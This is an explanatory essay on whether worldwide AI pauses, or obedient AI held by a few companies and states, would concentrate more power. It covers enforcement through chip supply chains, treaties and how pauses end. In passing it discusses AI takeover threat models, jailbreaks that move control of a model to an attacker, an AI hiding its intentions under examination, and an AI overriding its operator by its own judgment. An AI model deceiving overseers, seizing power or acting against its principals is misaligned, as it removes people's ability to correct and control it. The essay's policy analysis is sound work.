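# Whether global limits on AI or controllable AI in few hands would concentrate more power

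## The two dangers being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises two worries about power, and they support opposite policies. The first is that a worldwide limit on AI could give its enforcers a great deal of authority over everyone else, because they would have to inspect data centres, track computer chips and punish violators. The second is that if only a few organisations own the best AI, and it does what they want, they could do without the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation rulers have always needed.

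Researchers who agree on the older question of whether AI might escape human control can still disagree on this one. For example, two researchers can both expect AI to stay obedient, but one can conclude that limits are unnecessary and dangerous while the other concludes that the danger comes from that obedience.

### Models, training and kinds of restriction

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Developers find these numbers through training, in which they run the model on huge quantities of data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the results. The amount of calculation this takes is called training compute, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Running the finished model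 is called inference. Training a leading model is very expensive but each later use is cheap, so an organisation with enough chips can run a great many copies at once.

A limit on training new models leaves existing ones in use, and better chips keep making them cheaper to run. It also doesn't change who owns the chips, so a company barred from training new models can still use all its hardware to run the ones it has.

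A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the field advances. A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, which also allows it to cut them off. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

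Proposals to restrict AI come in four main kinds:

- A company pause, in which one developer or several stop training more capable models for a while. A 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked for six months of this. A leading developer could also do it alone and spend its lead on safety work, a possibility that Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, discusses as the "surgical" pause.
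- National licensing, under which only approved developers may train or release models above some threshold.
- A cap on capability or training compute, which leaves everyone below it free to catch up. The proposal Keep The Future Human is an example. It would close off artificial general intelligence (AGI), in its authors' sense of highly autonomous and general AI, along with superintelligence, and leave developers free to build narrow tools and passive question-answering systems.
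- A treaty, by which states bind one another to a pause, a cap or licensing and agree on some way of checking.

Limits on AI differ in who gets to decide. A company that pauses on its own can resume whenever it chooses. Licensing gives a national regulator a say over who enters the industry, and a treaty with real inspection gives somebody a say over what happens inside other countries.

### The September 2023 debate

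In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, hosted a written debate on pausing AI. According to Alexander, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they couldn't agree on what a pause was, whether one could work or whether it would help.

The participants came closer to agreeing on what a successful pause would contain. Governments would ban models above some level, for example the training compute of GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's leading model. Smaller models would stay unrestricted or face a regulator like the one for medicines. Governments would also monitor high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that did not join the pause. Opinions on timing ranged from a short pause just before dangerous AI arrived to a total stop. Nobody defended the open letter's plain six-month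 pause, although many had signed the letter.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued against pausing. Her position has two parts, and she meant each to stand without the other:

- A global pause that achieves what its advocates want is unlikely ever to come about.
- Even if the world did achieve one, it would do more harm than good in expectation, because the global governance needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny to an unacceptable level. She counts such a tyranny as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

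Showing that a treaty is feasible answers only the claim about likelihood. It makes the claim about tyranny more pressing, because a treaty could be oppressive only if countries signed it. Belrose also objected to pauses that bind only some countries, partly because of the hardware overhang, in which computing power builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Those objections are independent of the one about tyranny.

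She based the tyranny claim partly on an argument by Matthew Barnett, another participant, that keeping up a pause for decades would probably take something like a global police state. Alexander reports that Barnett was still willing to consider regulation through licensing.

David Manheim, who favoured a pause tied to a new regulator, replied to Belrose that most treaties do some good without fully succeeding and that none so far had led to global tyranny. Alexander called the worry about world dictatorship silly. He wrote that treaties typically fail because states do not sign them or because they do not work, and that even a public that dislikes AI would turn against a ban once it reached people's laptops. His argument comes close to agreeing with Belrose that an effective global pause is unlikely, but it does not address her claim about the harm a pause would do if states did enforce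 it. Past treaties are weak evidence about that harm, since few tried to restrict something so valuable and so easy to copy.

Quintin Pope, who shared Belrose's optimism about control, warned of the opposite danger, that AI centralises power by default. He judged regulation by whether it would make that better or worse.

Later that year Belrose and Pope published an essay, "AI is easy to control". They argue that even superhuman AI will remain far more controllable than people, because developers can adjust a model's parameters directly and can use each controllable generation of AI to help control the next. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to a reply by Steven Byrnes, a much more pessimistic researcher, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

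Other writers reach a similar policy conclusion but see the technology differently. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a tool like electricity or the internet, and argues that people can stay in control of it without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs.

After the debate, Manheim thought the participants disagreed mostly about predictions and little about values. If he is right, they would largely agree about which world is worse but disagree about how likely each policy is to bring it about.

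### Controllable by whom

Whether an AI is "controllable" depends on whose wishes count. An early dispute over jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, shows this. Belrose and Pope denied that jailbreaks prove AI is hard to control, arguing that a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling an AI. Sam Marks, commenting on Byrnes's reply, granted that the attacker had succeeded but objected that the developer had wanted a model that would refuse regardless of the prompt, and had failed. Both accounts fit the same event, because a jailbreak shifts control of the model from the developer to the attacker.

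People use "controllable" to describe at least three different properties of an AI. Suppose an interior ministry runs an AI that can read every message sent in the country, and the minister asks it for the opposition's private messages.

An AI that obeys its operator hands the letters over to the minister, to the next minister, and to anyone who seizes the ministry.

An AI that follows published rules does only what those rules allow. If they require a court warrant, it refuses to act until there is one. This limits what its operator can do with it, and outsiders can read the rules and object to them. However, the protection is only as good as the procedure for changing the rules. If the minister operating the AI can rewrite them overnight, the AI still effectively obeys the minister.

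An AI that serves society at large refuses to hand over the letters if doing so would harm the public, even if the minister orders it or the rules require it. But people disagree about what is good for the public. Either somebody decides what the AI should learn about it, or the AI decides for itself and no person is in charge.

In the narrower sense used here, controllable AI is AI that reliably does what those who train and run it intend, whether or not that is good for others. Only this obedience gives the operator unlimited use of the AI, and this sense of the term bears most directly on concentration of power. The controller is the person or body whose intentions the AI carries out. If different parties train and run the AI, then the contract, the law or physical possession of the weights determines who the controller is.

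The optimists' essay makes claims about values as well as obedience. Nate Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, complained that it confuses an AI's ability to work out what people want with an inclination to care about it. Pope replied in the comments that the essay makes the stronger claim that a model can easily adopt human values as a basis for its own decisions, so an aligned AI would come before one capable of destroying civilisation. If he is right, an AI with ordinary human values might refuse a tyrant's orders. But a developer who can adjust a model's parameters at will can also train it to obey, so easy control in the technical sense gives the public no assurance about which values a model will end up with.

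Some harms occur even when an AI works exactly as its operator intended, as the ministry's letter-reading AI does. The essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) lists mass surveillance and the strengthening of authoritarian governments among the problems that technical means alone cannot address.

### Four questions about power

Power is concentrated when a few people or bodies can decide for everyone else, and the rest cannot check or remove them. Wealth or influence alone is not enough. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs build on the sociologist Max Weber and define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They consider concentration extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched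 that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Their definition yields four questions to ask of any arrangement, whether a treaty or an unregulated market:

- Who holds the power? A cabinet of twenty differs from a single president with a loyal AI, even if both govern the same country.
- Over what? Stead and Hobbs separate political, economic, military and epistemic power, the last meaning control over what people can know.
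- Who can check the holder? Candidates include courts, voters, rival firms, foreign states and the holder's own staff.
- Can anyone undo it? Some arrangements lapse on a fixed date or end with a vote, and others strengthen themselves the longer they last.

A medicines regulator can keep a drug from a whole population, which is real power. But it has that power over only one kind of product, judges can overrule it, and a legislature can abolish it, so it falls well short of concentration of power. A licensing office for AI might have the same legal limits, but its power would grow if more of the economy and the state came to run on the models it licensed, even if the statute never changed.

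*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government. Somebody who used AI to seize one country would still be far from making decisions for the whole world.

### The possible holders, and the world without a restriction

Four kinds of holder come up in these arguments.

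Companies are the most obvious example of AI in few hands. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI, and that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Boards, customers, competitors and governments can still restrain these companies.

States have armies and police, and can compel a company to hand over what it has. Elections and courts restrain some states, but almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours.

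Belrose and Barnett fear concentrating power in an international body. No existing body has the authority to stop AI development everywhere, so a new one's powers, and the checks on them, would depend on what its founding states put in writing and whether they kept to it.

The remaining possibility is that the AI itself ends up with the power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales examines what it would mean for AI systems to seize power and leave people without it. He notes that the likelihood of this depends largely on empirical questions that philosophers are often badly placed to answer. The optimists think it very unlikely. Byrnes argues that it would remain likely even if control had an easy technical solution, because some people would not use it and others would deliberately build AI with strong aims of its own. For anyone who agrees with him, protection against AI takeover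 is a further reason to favour a pause, even if the pause does concentrate some power.

The few who control AI can also combine their power. In a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, the United States government fears being overtaken by China and merges the country's AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. Within a few years, the executives steer the council through the AI systems that advise it. Competition alone, without any treaty or pause, brings state and company power together in this scenario.

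A restriction should be judged by whether it would concentrate more power than its absence would, so showing that it would concentrate some power proves little. Both sides can make this comparison unfairly. An opponent of treaties can compare a global inspectorate with the present day, when power is still fairly spread out. By 80,000 Hours' figures, no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. But without restrictions AI will keep changing the distribution of power, so the present day is the wrong comparison. A supporter of treaties can make the reverse mistake by comparing a well-designed agreement with the worst kind of corporate takeover. Belrose herself insisted that people judge the pause governments would really adopt, not the one advocates would design. The world without a pause should be judged just as realistically, since governments will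 intervene there too, often in a hurry and because of military rivalry.

Tyranny might grow even without AI. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at around 20%, but he also thought that without AI, humanity was more likely than not to die out or decline severely over the next hundred years. He listed rising totalitarianism among the causes. On that view, the risks of a permanent ban include any tyranny that arises during it, even if enforcing the ban played no part. He still thought that short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot.

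## What it would take to enforce and end a worldwide pause

Belrose's warning about permanent tyranny relies largely on *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett's essay for the 2023 debate. Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would do good or harm and mostly left that question aside. He focused on a legal restriction with no fixed end date that delays the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose one.

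### Barnett's argument

Barnett's case against such a pause has four premises:

- Defecting pays enormously. AI can substitute for human labour, so a country that broke the pause might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.
- No existing authority can stop states from taking a gain like that. Governments have repeatedly tried to get rid of tax havens and failed, and a tax haven earns far less than a country with advanced AI would. A lasting pause would therefore probably need a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join.
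- Training keeps getting cheaper, so more and more people could break the ban.
- Much of that saving comes from ideas. Small teams find better training methods and publish them, so stopping this would take worldwide monitoring and a police force that suppresses what most people regard as free speech.

He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state. To show what that might look like, he quotes a vignette from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on how the world could keep cheap and catastrophically dangerous technologies from spreading. In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions, and nobody may take it off. The tag continuously uploads video and audio, which software interprets in real time. If the software detects something suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station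 reviews the feed and can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

Barnett admitted that his conclusion was uncertain and depended on how well humanity can coordinate. He argued that a pause would eventually fail without a police state, but he did not accuse its advocates of wanting one. He thought a police state would be preferable to an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he didn't think the arguments for catastrophe had shown that it was.

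He also feared that the damage would outlast the pause. He cited Germany, where people in the east are still substantially more likely to vote for socialist politicians, decades after reunification. This is good evidence that a regime can have a lasting effect on political opinion, but weaker evidence that the totalitarian culture he had in mind would last, since those voters are taking part in free elections.

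The premise that a country gains by defecting leaves out the danger it thinks AI poses to it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives an example with illustrative numbers. (Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and writes here only for himself.) A country thinks the risk of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. If the rival races, the country lowers the risk by racing too, but if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Each country then does best by doing what the other does, so an agreement between them needs much less enforcement than Barnett assumed.

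Carlsmith grants that a government will race no matter what others do if it doesn't believe in the danger. So Barnett's premise is strongest if governments share the optimists' view. A government that put the risk of extinction at about 1%, as Belrose and Pope do, would give up very little safety by defecting, so other countries would have to threaten or coerce it to keep it in the pause.

### How quickly training gets cheaper

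Bostrom's tag is designed for a danger that one person could create at home. AI training could become that kind of danger if its cost falls far enough.

Barnett's figures, from 2023, are estimates of where costs might end up. Using Carlsmith's earlier work on how much computation the human brain performs, he reasoned that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which at the time cost on the order of $1 million. That is 10^15 operations a second for about 32 years, roughly the time a person needs to grow up and master a profession. He saw no reason for costs to stop falling there, because the brain did not evolve to be cheap to manufacture. Once someone had trained such a model, others could copy it cheaply and perhaps run it on consumer devices. The brain shows that human intelligence can run on 12 watts, but it doesn't show how to train an AI so economically.

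Savings from hardware come more slowly. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made hardware ten times as expensive, it would take about 3.3 halvings to undo the rise, or a little over eight years at 2.5 years each. Barnett considered a rise of 1000% and similarly estimated that undoing it would take about a decade. The calculation assumes that somebody keeps making better chips throughout the ban, which would not be true if the ban closed the factories.

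Better training methods, or algorithmic progress, cut costs much faster. Barnett cited an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the compute needed for a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months, with wide uncertainty. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues of a halving every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year (1.8 to 5.3).

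If algorithms improved by a factor of 3 a year, that alone would undo a tenfold rise in cost in about 2.1 years. At a factor of 6, slightly beyond the fast end of that interval, it would take about 1.3 years. If hardware prices also kept halving every 2.5 years, the times would drop to about 1.7 and 1.1 years.

More recent work has not settled the rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four measures of algorithmic efficiency and gives half the weight to declines in the price of inference. The raw price of a fixed level of capability has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the benchmark. That is much faster than the estimate by Ho and colleagues, but the drop also reflects cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and developers who spend extra compute on training to make a model cheaper to run. After an adjustment for hardware, the algorithmic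 part is close to the rate for training, although the adjusted estimate covers only two benchmarks and a small set of open models over a short period. Falling inference prices are therefore a poor guide to how quickly secret training would get cheaper.

A pause would also change the rate of algorithmic progress. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if fewer people work on it and they have less compute for experiments, but he notes that AI systems doing the research could speed it up. He calculates that, at the central rate from Ho and colleagues, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years, with a range of under three to almost eight years across the whole interval of estimated rates.

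Barnett therefore seems right that a ban would eventually stop working if it only made computing more expensive, and this would probably happen well before the decade he allowed. A ban that kept chips out of reach would be more durable.

### Enforcement through the chip supply chain

The police Barnett describes would have to look for people with ideas, who could be anywhere, whereas more recent proposals mostly involve looking for chips, which come from very few places.

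*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists the bottlenecks in AI chip production. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging process that frontier AI chips need. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory. Enforcers could follow every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a data centre they control. In the worst case, they could halt production by closing a handful of plants.

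*How to Catch a GPU* also judges that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would have to be so large and complex. Data centres are much easier to conceal, so *We need a hardware moratorium now* proposes stopping chip production instead of trying to control who uses the chips.

Enforcement of this kind puts inspectors in factories and data centres and doesn't require anybody to watch the general public. But it gives a lot of power to the few governments that host the bottlenecks, because they could decide which countries get advanced chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats the concentration of the supply chain as a "governance asset" and recommends that governments let chipmaking equipment spread only to jurisdictions likely to comply with some future verification regime. This would preserve the host governments' power, and a later pause would need fewer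 inspectors. But most countries would stay dependent on a few, even if no pause ever followed.

Controls on new chips don't cover existing ones, and governments would still have to decide where to set the limit. *AI breakout time* argues that current models already help researchers build their successors, so the last steps towards a dangerous capability take less time than the earlier ones. If governments freeze development close to that capability, a violator could reach it sooner, leaving everyone else less time to react.

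*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the two leading AI powers as a game in which either side might cheat. Even if both comply, the world's stock of computing power keeps growing, so a secret project would need less time to reach the frozen frontier in the third year than in the first. The results depend heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the paper's baseline cost, both sides have reason to keep cooperating until about month 32, but at twice the baseline they have no reason to start. These numbers come from one calibration and are not a forecast, but they suggest that halting the growth of training hardware would help a pause last.

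### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on how to enforce and end a worldwide pause in AI development. Nautilus interviewed two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday call the plan a "hardwired pause" in their article *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English.

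Training requires operations that inference does not, because the chip must calculate how each parameter should change and store the new values. An inference-only chip restricts those operations, which makes it useless in practice for training a new frontier model. Some designs go further and build the architecture and weights of one approved model into the circuits.

The pause would work roughly like this:

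1. The United States and China, and preferably other states, agree to stop training new frontier models for perhaps ten years.
2. Governments find and register the training-capable chips that already exist, and verify that nobody is training on them.
3. Chipmakers stop producing training-capable chips and start producing inference-only ones.
4. As the new chips arrive, data centres phase out the old ones, so that nobody can use them to restart the race.
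5. With enough cooperation, some training-capable chips could stay in internationally governed "scientific preserves", for research that is declared and transparent.

Businesses would keep the AI they have, and it might get cheaper. Chips built for a single model already exist, but few buyers want them because a better model soon comes along. A pause would mostly remove that objection.

Eichengreen and colleagues identify the same supply chokepoints as *How to Catch a GPU* and add some further upstream. Shipping an ASML machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from one German firm, Zeiss. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from only a few places. Fithian told Nautilus that China has come closest to building the whole supply chain at home but still needs components from abroad.

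Fithian expects most existing chips to be easy to find because they are expensive and leave long paper trails. A business that hid $10 million of computer equipment from the tax authorities would lose a large deduction. This is convincing for companies, but a government that wanted to hide its own chips would have no tax deduction to lose.

Someone who wanted to cheat on a pause would need a great deal of hardware. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips, according to Fithian. Eichengreen and colleagues think that training a significantly more capable model would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Throughout that time, the cheat would have to convince the world that the chips were being used for something else, such as serving customers. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that nobody may be able to detect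 a small model being trained on a single computer.

They argue that a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly algorithmic progress makes training more efficient. The table shows how many chips would later be enough for a training run that needs 100,000 today, if it took the same time, algorithmic progress continued at a constant rate, and the chips themselves did not improve.

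| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Time to undo a tenfold rise in cost | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (slow end of the estimate by Ho and colleagues) | 3.9 years | about 5,100 | about 260 |
| 3 (close to their central estimate) | 2.1 years | about 410 | about 2 |
| 6 (slightly beyond their fast end) | 1.3 years | about 13 | fewer than 1 |

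If algorithms kept improving at anything like recent rates, inspectors would have to find a few hundred chips by the fifth year, rather than 100,000. The real number could be higher, because these figures are for repeating a model that already exists, and a dangerous advance would take more. Progress would also probably slow once researchers ran short of chips for experiments. Still, a ten-year pause seems to need algorithmic progress to slow sharply, either because of that shortage or because governments restrict the research itself.

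The people who wrote the plan acknowledge several of its other weak points. Fithian says the tools for verifying what a chip is doing are still being developed and will take time to become reliable. In Mint, the three warn that policymakers may lack the patience for a long agreement, that it could fail without a thorough census of existing chips, and that the developers of today's frontier models could become privileged monopolists unless regulation stops them. They respond to the temptation to cheat by arguing that the United States and China would be playing a repeated game, in which a quick gain could be outweighed by later losses if the agreement broke down.

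The plan would also give new power to whoever approves AI models. Holliday told Nautilus that inference-only chips could be limited to running models that have passed some safety standard. Once the older chips were gone, the approvers would decide which AI the world could run at scale.

### The MIRI draft treaty and limits on research

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP and ban research it considers dangerous. People could keep using today's AI applications. The halt would have no set end date and would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks.

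*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how the monitoring would work. Governments would try to locate all but the smallest clusters of chips, then check that each one does only what the treaty permits, such as running existing models. To enforce the limits on research, they could also review training runs for new methods and inspect the training data.

The same paper acknowledges that these checks apply only to monitored chips, so they can't rule out a secret data centre that develops better algorithms and uses them to train models. AI models can also increasingly do research themselves, so inspectors would have to make sure that nobody uses a permitted model for forbidden work. Because inference needs relatively few chips, they could be confident of this only if they monitored and classified the activity on virtually all the relevant clusters.

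That last requirement would affect ordinary people much more directly than counting chips would. If software must classify what models are doing everywhere, it has to examine in some way what users ask of them. The classifier might look only for AI research and keep no other data, but a government that controlled it could make it look for other things. Much would therefore depend on who could inspect and change it.

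Inspectors could police research more narrowly. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published in AI Frontiers, describes a plan in which inspectors from the United States and China would work inside the leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access and could read, but not alter, internal messages, work logs, code and data on computer use. They could probably verify compliance with quite detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research autonomously. The inspectors would monitor employees of a few companies, using systems those companies already operate. But they would learn the secrets of their own country's competitors, and they would not find a project outside those companies.

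Carlsmith makes roughly the same distinction. He thinks a large coalition of nations could use controls on compute to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building potentially world-ending AI. But the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was doing secret research, even within one country, "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself", and he finds it much scarier than what compute controls require. States do cheat on research bans that nobody can check. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years, across many sites, in violation of a convention that lacked effective verification.

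The hardwired pause and the MIRI draft therefore require different powers. The hardwired pause mainly monitors factories, chipmaking equipment and existing chips. It strengthens the governments at the chokepoints, along with whoever approves models and runs the scientific preserves. Its controls apply to hardware, so a researcher could write down a new idea without breaking any rule but would need access to a preserve to test it at scale. The MIRI draft monitors both what chips compute and what researchers do, so it also gives the coalition's officials the power to decide which research counts as dangerous.

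A pause of several years doesn't seem to need anything like the freedom tag, but Barnett's argument is much harder to dismiss for a pause of several decades. Carlsmith, who favours serious efforts at restraint, also thinks the difficulty of restricting algorithms is a serious and perhaps fatal obstacle to pauses that long.

### How pauses end

A pause that expires on schedule is much less threatening than one that becomes permanent. Barnett collected examples of both.

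Scientists lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research fairly quickly. He counts as similar cases the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and the American medicines regulator's partial 2013 moratorium on genetic screening. By contrast, a 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground turned into the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Bans on human cloning and on inheritable edits to the human genome have also lasted, and he is unsure whether they will ever be lifted.

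A pause can also become indefinite without anyone planning it. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, after the Fukushima accident, was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. In the United States, building nuclear plants remained legal, but regulators could keep tightening the rules, and capacity has barely grown since 1990.

Barnett chose these few examples himself, so they can't show how likely an AI pause is to become permanent. They do show that calling a ban temporary doesn't guarantee it will end. They are also some evidence against his fear of a police state, because none of the lasting bans needed one. However, those bans were easier to keep. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, and the 1963 treaty let states go on testing underground. Human cloning didn't offer any country the chance to become the richest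 in the world.

Barnett expected an AI pause to be extended by default because developers would have to prove that their systems were safe. A company can hardly do that if the main worry is that an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, and he doubted that anyone could do it within decades. People who feared for their jobs or preferred things as they were might also push to keep the ban.

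Carlsmith agrees that demanding proof would be a mistake, and suggests comparing the benefits and harms of each further year of delay. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year, and an average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, delay is worthwhile only while it lowers the danger from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. He thinks research could easily achieve that for several years, but perhaps not for decades. This test could end a pause without requiring proof of safety, but somebody would have to estimate the remaining danger every year, and people who benefit from the pause, or from ending it, will disagree about the estimate.

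### Hardware overhang

Because of the overhang, Belrose thought the end of a pause could be its most dangerous moment. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, the same sum would buy at least 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments lifted the pause all at once, capabilities might jump faster than anyone could test the new systems. The jump could also give immense power to one or a few AIs.

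Lifting the pause gradually would help, but Belrose did not think it would solve the problem. The hardware that developers could legally train on would still improve faster during the phase-out than it would have without a pause. She also doubted that governments would manage a careful schedule, since the question might have become a culture-war issue by then.

Barnett drew a different conclusion from the same mechanism. If everyone can foresee the jump, governments may keep extending the pause because they are afraid to end it, and each extension makes the jump larger. Overhang could therefore make a temporary emergency power permanent without anyone intending it.

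Belrose aimed her argument at proposals that stop training without restricting hardware, as most did in 2023. The hardwired pause removes part of the problem. Data centres would phase out their old training-capable chips during the pause, so developers would end it with fewer than they had at the start. They would have to order new ones from a small number of factories, which takes time and is hard to hide.

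The rest of the overhang would remain. Factories would keep producing inference-only chips, and much of what they learned about making circuits smaller and cheaper would presumably carry over to training chips later. Algorithms are the larger worry. If the compute needed for training fell by a factor of 3 every year, it would fall about 59,000-fold in ten years, compared with Belrose's factor of 16 from hardware. Algorithms are unlikely to improve that fast during a real pause, for the reasons Carlsmith gives. But even at half the usual rate on a logarithmic scale, the compute needed would fall about 240-fold, still much more than hardware would have contributed.

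Carlsmith would avoid a sudden end to the pause by requiring developers to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability. The restrictions would continue from one level to the next. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause, after which the race resumes. Capabilities would advance in many small steps rather than one large jump, but the world would also need a body that keeps deciding who may proceed.

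### Who decides when to restart

Carlsmith thinks a regulator with the power to stop or allow AI development would be fairly easy to design within one country. Companies would go on competing, and each would submit a safety case for its next model to the regulator, which would build no AI itself, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making any. The regulator wouldn't control the resulting AI, and governments already have this kind of power over many technologies.

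Rival countries have no neutral regulator to do the job. Suppose the United States wants to train a more capable model and asks an international body for approval. To judge whether the model is safe, the body's staff may need to study the American project's most valuable secrets. Some of the staff may come from China or secretly work for it, so the United States would expect the secrets to leak. Leaks would also help any secret project elsewhere. The countries could share everything, but then the leader would give up its advantage and the separate projects would start to merge into one. They could also approve nothing, but then the pause would have no orderly way to end.

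This is why Carlsmith's most salient concern about restraint doing more harm than good is that it could concentrate power. The concern becomes serious when restraint leads countries to merge AI development into a single project, or when one country uses overwhelming military power, possibly supplied by AI, to impose the rules on everyone else. He is uneasy about imposing rules this way even if the dominant country or coalition is democratic. The concern doesn't apply much to a company that drops out of the race on its own, or to most domestic regulation.

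He also worries that if democracies are ahead and slow down, or share their secrets to make approvals possible, authoritarian governments could catch up and perhaps dominate permanently. He thinks some people concerned with AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off.

But Carlsmith leaves open whether restraint would concentrate more power overall. Unrestrained development could also concentrate power in companies and governments, and a slower pace would give societies more time to adapt their checks and balances. Even a country that saw no danger of losing control of AI might join an agreement to stop a rival from trying to gain military supremacy. He warns people whose main concern is losing control of AI not to assume that restraint also helps with concentrated power.

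He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency, and writing in sunset clauses so that the powers lapse unless governments renew them. A sunset clause fits a simple freeze well, because inspectors who only count chips and watch factories can stop work on the agreed date. It fits his preferred arrangement less well, because a body that approves each new level of capability has work to do for as long as AI keeps improving, and governments would have a safety reason to renew its powers each time they were due to lapse.

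## Whether a slowdown protects the companies already ahead

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday warned that their own hardwired pause could turn today's leading developers into privileged monopolists. In the autumn of 2026, smaller AI companies and consumers made much the same charge against milder slowdowns, which the heads of the leading companies had proposed themselves. The charge covers three different mechanisms:

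- A freeze stops every developer where it is, so one that is behind cannot catch up.
- Rivals that agree to slow down together save the money they would have spent outdoing each other, much as a cartel does when its members agree to produce less.
- Licences and compulsory tests cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so the small one may not be able to afford them.

A policy can have one of these effects without the others. For example, a government-ordered freeze involves no cartel, and a cartel can leave outsiders free to catch up.

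### The slowdown proposals

On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He proposed that each frontier company let outside evaluators work on its premises, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He wrote that this did not mean halting training, and he expected a coordinated slowdown to buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

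According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), Amodei would slow down AI development only as far as the American lead over China allows. He would protect that lead by refusing to sell China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and by acting against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's model.

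On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a federal law to slow frontier development, though he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the law, which would apply only to frontier companies. Regulators could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next frontier models. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. An agency would set the thresholds and stop developers from crossing them without matching improvements in safety.

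Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continued. The company is also trying a shorter waiting period of 14 days.

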